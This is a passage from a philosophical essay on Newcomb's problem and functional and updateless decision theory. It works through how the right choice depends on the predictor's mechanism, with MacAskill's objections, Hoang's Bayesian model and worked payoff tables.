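It may also seem impossible to suppose that a fixed function returns something it doesn't. Kocurek argues in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that most agents never face this problem. Someone who doesn't know which algorithm they run can suppose that "my algorithm" returns "two boxes" by imagining that they run a different algorithm, which is possible. The problem remains for an agent that knows its own code and holds it fixed in the supposition. Artificial agents may well be like this, and Dai's framework assumes that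 they are. Kocurek thinks existing accounts of reasoning from impossible premises can handle these cases too, but considers it an open question which account is best. One suggestion is that artificial agents could learn which dependency graphs earn them the most.

### Predictors fitted to data

A predictor may fit a model to data about the agent and people like it, without any theory of the agent's code. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, works out when one-boxing is better against such a predictor. The player has two parts, a decision system that chooses and an epistemic system that forms beliefs, including beliefs about what the decision system will do. The predictor starts from the same prior as the player and has all the player's data plus some more. She calculates a probability ω that the player will one-box, then fills the opaque box with probability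 ω.

The player doesn't know ω. Let p be its mean according to the player's epistemic system, and σ² its variance. Since the predictor knows everything the player knows, p is also the player's own probability of one-boxing. For a given ω, the contents of the box and the choice are independent, so the chance of a full box together with one-boxing is ω × ω. Averaging over ω gives p² + σ². Dividing by p gives

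a = p + σ²/p,

and the same steps for two-boxing give

b = p − σ²/(1 − p).

The gap is therefore σ²/(p(1 − p)), and one-boxing is at least as good when this ratio is K/M or more. The denominator measures the player's uncertainty about the choice, and the numerator measures how far the player expects the predictor's extra data to move her away from p. The following figures assume p = 0.5 and two equally likely values of ω.

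| Possible values of ω | Gap | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 only | 0 | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| 0.49 or 0.51 | 0.0004 | 500,200 | 500,800 |
| 0.48 or 0.52 | 0.0016 | 500,800 | 500,200 |
| 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.04 | 520,000 | 481,000 |
| 0.053 or 0.947 | 0.8 | 900,000 | 101,000 |
| 0 or 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

Hoang concludes that the player should one-box against a predictor who knows a lot more about the player's decision system than the player does. This holds for any payoffs with M above K, but with the usual payoffs the predictor doesn't need to know a lot more. Extra insight that typically moves its prediction by 1.6 percentage points is enough. If the clear box held 900,000, the gap would have to be 0.9, which would require a nearly omniscient predictor.

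The row with 0.053 and 0.947 has the same figures as the example of the two programs with one author because the data have the same role as the programmer's habit. If the player obtains the predictor's data, it can work out ω. Its choice then gives it no further evidence about the box, so it prefers to two-box. The same happens if the player thinks the predictor has no more data than the player has.

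The theorem doesn't cover a predictor and a player who each have data the other lacks, though Hoang expects a similar result. It also doesn't cover logical uncertainty. A player may know its decision algorithm and all the inputs and still be unable to tell what it will choose without running the algorithm, and Hoang grants that the ordinary laws of probability don't account for this. The credences about S and Q obey the same arithmetic, but they need a different justification.

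Hoang's player also conditions, so it can mistake a shared trait for dependence. A LessWrong commenter invented a host who interviews his guests for hours, then offers them a clear box with 1 dollar and an opaque box with 1,000 dollars or nothing. The opaque box held the money for 40 of the 185 guests who one-boxed and 31 of the 278 who two-boxed, so one-boxers left with 216 dollars on average and two-boxers with 113. But the host ignores every answer except one, and fills the box for guests who believe in God. Believers one-box 56 percent of the time, and atheists 37 percent. A guest who knows the rule and whether they are a believer gains a dollar by taking both boxes.

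### People who read each other

Soares argues that most decisions involving other people resemble Newcomb's problem, because people constantly reveal how they make decisions through their faces, voices and habits, and others act on it. Those others often misread them, but their readings only have to be better than chance for the resemblance to hold.

One of Soares's examples is a job interview worth $100,000 to the candidate. A candidate who looks confident gets the job, whether they then act boldly or timidly. One who looks shy gets nothing for acting timidly and loses the equivalent of $10 for acting boldly, because the interviewer laughs. Once the interview has begun, acting timidly can't do worse than acting boldly. But people who are going to act boldly tend to look confident beforehand, and in his simple version they always do. Suppose instead that they look confident 60 percent of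 the time, and that people who are going to act timidly look confident 40 percent of the time. Acting boldly is then worth $59,996 on average, and acting timidly $40,000.

Soares first wrote that the leaked information only has to correlate with the action. A commenter objected that this is also true of the smoking lesion, and that the signals must be ones that would change if the person were going to act differently. Soares agreed and added this requirement to his text. The commenter also doubted that the interview meets the requirement, since a fear of being laughed at might cause both the shy manner and the timid behaviour. If so, a nervous candidate who resolves to be bold will look as shy as before, and the resolution costs 10 dollars whenever the interviewer notices.

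## Should the choice depend on how the predictor works?

An updateless agent should one-box against a predictor that runs the agent's code and errs one time in ten, but two-box against an equally accurate predictor that goes only by eye colour. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill objects to theories that draw this distinction. He argues that they recommend taking both boxes too often, that their advice must change at some arbitrary point as predictors become more sophisticated, and that no fact determines which kind a given predictor is.

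### A predictor who checks passports

MacAskill's example is a predictor who knows only whether the agent is Scottish or English, in a world where Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. Other predictors might look up what the agent did in the past, or paint the clear box in the agent's favourite colour, knowing the agent will find it hard to leave. None runs the agent's algorithm, but all can beat chance, which is enough for a Newcomb problem. On the most natural reading of functional decision theory, these predictions are merely correlated with the agent's choice, so the theory recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill concludes that it recommends two-boxing against most possible predictors. Yet the intuition in favour of one-boxing was a main reason for proposing the theory, and he doesn't think that intuition depended on the predictor's method.

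Suppose half of the people are Scots and half are English, and 90 percent of the Scots and 10 percent of the English one-box. If the predictor fills the opaque box for every Scot and for nobody else, she is right 90 percent of the time.

| | Average for one-boxers | Average for two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Scots | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| English | 0 | 1,000 |
| Everyone | 900,000 | 101,000 |

The bottom row is the same as in the noise model, but one-boxers do better overall only because most of them are Scots. Within each nation, two-boxers get $1,000 more than one-boxers.

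Several commenters answered MacAskill that two-boxing is correct here. One of them, who had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, wrote that what matters is whether the predictor uses features that the agent can control by deciding to one-box. Another pointed out that evidential decision theory might also recommend two-boxing, because an English agent that knows it is English has no chance of the million whatever it does. Abram Demski had suggested the same reply for a draft, and MacAskill answered that accepting it would remove much of the motivation for functional decision theory. The reply still succeeds, because MacAskill gives no reason to think that people who favour one-boxing would still do so after learning that the predictor only checks passports.

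*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), an essay written partly in reply to MacAskill, considers whether the English could profit by faking a Scottish accent. They could if the accent fooled the predictor, but the predictor would then be responding to accent, not nationality. The agent's program controls the accent, so in that case an English agent should fake it, take both boxes and get $1,001,000.

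A predictor who looks up past choices is a harder case, because those choices were also outputs of S. If the agent can't tell the earlier problems from the present one, S received the same input each time, so the record works like an exact call to S. If it can, S could one-box in the earlier problems and two-box in this one. MacAskill's description fits both cases.

Demski suggested that even a prediction based on nationality might depend partly on the agent's choice. Suppose that a tenth of all Scots, including the agent, heard a certain fairy tale as children, and that this is connected with why they two-box. If the agent one-boxed instead, the others who heard the tale might do so too. If the predictor assumes that the agent will do what most Scots do, this shift changes the prediction only when the Scots who one-box without having heard the tale make up between 40 and 50 percent of the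 nation. An agent that considers every figure from 0 to 90 percent equally likely gives this a one-in-nine chance. The dependence gap is then 0.11, which is enough to favour one-boxing with the usual payoffs. If the agent knows that the figure is 80 percent, the gap is zero.

This reply moves the difficulty to the question of whether the other listeners' choices would change with the agent's. MacAskill anticipated this problem, writing that functional decision theory is "a promissory note" without an account of subjunctive dependence. Demski answered that causal decision theory also takes its causal graph as given. He added that a robot playing repeatedly against an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to learn that it controls the copy than that the two run on separate computers and are causally independent. He may be right, but functional decision theory still needs an account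 of subjunctive dependence.

### A person between the cause and the box

MacAskill's second objection starts with a physical condition, such as a brain lesion, that tends to make people one-box and also causes money to appear in the opaque box. Functional decision theory treats this as a mere regularity and recommends two-boxing. MacAskill then changes the case so that another person examines the lesion and puts the money in the box if the lesion will make the agent one-box. He presumes that the theory's supporters would now want to one-box, because somebody is making a prediction. He finds it arbitrary that this person's presence should matter, and asks what happens if she only half understands what she is doing.

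The commenter who had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* rejected the presumption. The agent should one-box only if the lesion depends on the decision, and it doesn't. In the world program, the prediction line reads the lesion whether the predictor is a person or a chemical reaction. This fully answers the first version of the objection.

Examples from two other critics support the same answer. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog considers letting the agent count correlations only when they involve other algorithms. But if an algorithm checked people for the smoking lesion and damaged the health of those who had it, the agent would have to stop smoking for no good reason. The choice therefore shouldn't depend on whether an algorithm is involved.

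Dependence can also exist when nobody predicts anything, because two people use the same decision procedure. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), imagines a man who is sure that having children would make him miserable. His father probably faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory, and the son would rather exist miserably than not at all. If the theory recommended having no children, he would probably never have been born, so under the theory he should have them. Schwarz thinks this advice is absurd, since a causal decision theorist in the same position has a better life.

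### When the agent is unsure of the mechanism

In practice an agent may not know which kind of predictor it faces. Let q be its credence that the prediction is a noisy exact call with a gap of 0.8, and let the rest of its credence go to an independent program with a gap of zero. The overall gap is 0.8q, so one-boxing is better when

q > K/(0.8M).

With the usual payoffs, the threshold is 0.00125, or one in 800, the same as for a separate program. If K is half of M, the threshold rises to 0.625. The table uses M = 1,000,000 and K = 500,000, and assumes that the independent program fills the opaque box half the time. A different fill rate would change both columns equally.

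| Credence q in the noisy exact call | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.5 | 700,000 | 800,000 |
| 0.62 | 748,000 | 752,000 |
| 0.625 | 750,000 | 750,000 |
| 0.63 | 752,000 | 748,000 |
| 1 | 900,000 | 600,000 |

The better choice switches at q = 0.625, but the value of each option changes gradually. As q increases, the value of the better option falls steadily from 1,000,000 dollars to 750,000 at the threshold, then rises steadily to 900,000. The two options are worth almost the same near the threshold, so an agent whose estimate of q is off by 0.01 loses at most 8,000 dollars by choosing wrongly.

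Commenters gave everyday examples of such jumps. A traveller switches hotels once a gradually rising price gets high enough, and an uninsured person buys insurance once a growing risk gets large enough. Demski noted that causal decision theory also jumps if a coin decides which of two causal structures the agent faces, since a slight change in the coin's bias can reverse the theory's advice. These replies successfully answer the complaint that a small change in the agent's beliefs shouldn't reverse its choice.

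### When the predictor herself changes gradually

But MacAskill's second version of the objection doesn't involve uncertainty. He imagines a lesion-like process that becomes more complicated and more like a predictor in tiny physical steps, and the agent may know exactly which step it faces. If every process either depends on the agent's output or doesn't, q is 0 or 1 at each step. With the payoffs in the table, some single step would raise the value of one-boxing from 500,000 to 900,000 and lower the value of two-boxing from 1,000,000 to 600,000. In the hotel and insurance cases, by contrast, the values on each side of the switch are nearly equal.

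Not every gradual series has such a step. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely situations, which the predictor can tell apart but the agent can't. The predictor runs S in n of them and relies on a fixed questionnaire in the others. The gap is then n/1,000, and each additional situation in which she runs S makes one-boxing 1,000 dollars more attractive. With K = 500,000, the choice switches to one-boxing once n passes 500, but no single step matters much.

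In other series, a small change does have a large effect. Replacing the line "prediction = S(x)" with a constant is one edit, and it reduces the gap from 1 to 0. Causal decision theorists accept similar jumps, because cutting one wire in a burglar alarm can stop a break-in from having any effect on the police. Demski asked MacAskill whether tiny physical changes could alter a causal structure just as sharply. They can, so a jump is not a problem when we can identify the part responsible for it.

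*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* accepts that the right choice can flip depending on how the predictor works, and it finds two such flips. It recommends two-boxing against a predictor who uses nationality, and usually also against a perceptive person who relies on gut instinct. It recommends one-boxing against a full simulator, unless the agent can detect whether it is inside the simulation. In that case the agent should one-box in the simulation and two-box in reality, like the agent that notices the cold room. The advice about the perceptive person is doubtful with the usual payoffs, because the gap will exceed 0.001 if her instinct responds even slightly to the agent's actual decision. The advice makes more sense when the clear box is worth half a million.

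The objection still applies when a process gradually comes to resemble S and no single step turns it into a copy. One could say that dependence comes in degrees and that the gap rises gradually, but nobody has said how to measure those degrees. The agent also can't fall back on q if it already knows every physical detail, because it could then be uncertain only about some further fact, and MacAskill's third objection is that no such fact exists.

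### Two calculators

MacAskill compares an ordinary calculator with one from a foreign land that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one does not. The two run different algorithms if the sign has its usual meaning, but the same algorithm in different notation if people in the foreign land use the sign the other way round. MacAskill thinks there is no deeper fact about which description is right. He concludes that whether a predictor runs the agent's algorithm depends on an arbitrary choice of interpretation, and so does the advice.

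One commenter replied that the calculators are isomorphic, meaning that a consistent relabelling turns the behaviour of one into the behaviour of the other. The agent can treat such programs as the same program. If it returns "two-box" while its simulation returns "deux boites", it can still work out what follows from each answer. Differences in weight, speed or power consumption between the two processes don't affect the boxes.

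In a world program this reply succeeds, because the lines after the simulation determine what its output means. If the program fills the opaque box when the simulation outputs "une boite", S should one-box. If it fills the box when the output is "deux boites", the gap is −1 and S should two-box, which yields 1,001,000 dollars. Observers may disagree about whether the second machine is a bad predictor or a good one with an odd notation, but they will calculate the same payoffs.

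But even if the outputs of two processes match on one input after relabelling, that doesn't establish dependence. In the plain version of Newcomb's problem, S receives only one input and returns only one output. Suppose that S returns "two boxes" and that the predictor always prints "one box". If we let her "one box" stand for the agent's "two boxes", the outputs match, but she would have printed "one box" whatever S returned.

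MacAskill extends this point. On most accounts of computation, one physical process can run very many algorithms at once, because we can map its states in different ways. Part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm. If the agent then supposes that its algorithm returns something different, it must also suppose that the economy is different. This could change the value of its options for reasons that have nothing to do with the boxes.

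*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* tries to exclude such matches by requiring an isomorphism to be exploitable. The agent must understand how changing its own responses would affect the world, and must expect to do better by changing them than by following causal decision theory. If it finds no such isomorphism, it follows causal decision theory. Nobody has proposed a plausible isomorphism between a person's brain and the US economy. The essay rules out a gene that predicts two-boxing because establishing the link would require seeing the gene change with the agent's decision.

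This is a sensible working rule, and it also excludes the predictor that always prints "one box". But the difficulty remains, because the rule relies on knowing what would change if the agent responded differently. The essay admits that finding useful isomorphisms can be arbitrarily hard, and that agents with different abilities will legitimately decide differently. A relabelling is also either correct or not, so by itself it gives no gap for a predictor whose code only partly resembles S.

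Demski answered the calculator example by saying that he needs facts about which computation a process is running anyway, for example to say whether an organism is suffering. He agreed that a satisfactory account must not imply that every process runs every algorithm, and called this one of the main obstacles. He also suggested that judgements of dependence might be subjective, as a Bayesian's prior probabilities are, but conceded that less indeterminacy is still better.

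### Where the program ends and its data begin

The economist Robin Hanson raised a related problem about the agent itself, which is that there is more than one way to divide a physical object into a program and its data. At one extreme, every object runs the same program, the laws of physics, and its particles are the data. An agent that saw itself this way would choose as if it controlled everything in the universe. At the other extreme, each physical state is a separate program with no data, and the agent would choose as if it controlled only itself. Advice to choose as if you controlled the output of "the computation you implement" could therefore mean many things.

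Yudkowsky replied that an agent doesn't have to choose one description. If someone enters 3 + 3 and a calculator shows 6, we can take this as a fact about the sum, about the circuit, or about whether the sum is even. Sound reasoning from any of these facts should give compatible conclusions about a second calculator. The agent only needs to work out what else follows from one mathematical fact, the output of its decision formula. He admitted that his theory assumes a "magic module" for this reasoning, and that building one is an unsolved problem.

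Another commenter proposed taking the division into program and data as an input to the theory, like the agent's prior and utility function. Causal decision theory also needs a specification of what the agent controls, since its formula doesn't rule out counting both players' moves in a Prisoner's Dilemma as one player's options. The proposal works well for an artificial agent whose programmers wrote S as a separate piece of code. It helps less when two players run similar but not identical programs, because we can know the boundaries of one program without knowing how its output bears on the other's.

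### Supposing that a function returns something else

MacAskill also objects to supposing that a fixed function returns something it doesn't. He considers one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, a world in which 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336. Since the laws of nature rely on mathematics, he imagines that such a world has no atoms or electrons and nothing of value.

Schwarz makes a similar point using proofs by contradiction, in which mathematicians accept whatever follows from a false assumption. On this way of supposing, if the theory recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty, contain a million, and contain a round square. He also asks whether supposing that the theory gives different advice on this problem changes its advice on other problems. If its advice on those problems changes too, the agent might choose an act here because of the benefits of a different act elsewhere.

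Levinstein and Soares have no full theory of when two algorithms are similar enough. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is no fact for such a theory to describe, and concludes that functional decision theory gives no advice, even in Newcomb's problem, unless the simulation is exact. This conclusion applies to a separate program that only resembles S, but not to a predictor who makes an exact call and then an error. Her model is exact although her predictions are not, and the error rate gives a and b. The same is true of a simplified agent whose code visibly calls S.

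Demski at first replied that physics is mathematics, so causal decision theory must suppose mathematical falsehoods too. Another commenter answered that we can describe a physical system as being in a different state without changing any mathematics, and Demski withdrew the argument. Schwarz also denies that causal decision theory needs impossible scenarios. He says that when we ask what would happen if someone took one box, we imagine that their decision function returns "one box". He suggests, much as Kocurek does, that an agent using functional decision theory could suppose that it is the kind of agent who one-boxes here. But we would still need to know whether the predictor would have noticed this.

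### How updateless theories fare

Demski told MacAskill that updateless decision theory is a clearer target because it has a definite standard of success. For a game with one player, specified chances and specified information, it gives the best policy without supposing anything impossible. A world program can be analysed as such a game if every call to S is visible.

The calculators and Hanson's question pose no problem for such a program, because the code specifies what S is and where its output goes. Schwarz's worry about advice on other problems doesn't arise either, at least in UDT1.1, which chooses a whole policy. An updateless agent does take both boxes when the predictor checks passports, but her accuracy was never its reason for one-boxing. Any jump in its payoffs comes from an identifiable change in the code.

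Schwarz's case of the father and son carries over to programs that call the agent if the father's decision was a call to S on the same input. The disagreement about Bomb also carries over, and it has little to do with the predictor's mechanism.

The objections about similarity apply again when somebody has to write a world program for a real predictor, or when the predictor is a separate program. Dai's "mathematical intuition" must then supply the gap. Two people who study the same psychologist might reasonably write different prediction lines, one with a gap of 0.8 and the other with a gap of zero. If the clear box holds half a million, one-boxing is better under the first program and two-boxing is better under the second. An agent that finds the two programs equally likely should take both boxes, because one-boxing is better only if the first program's probability is above 0.625.
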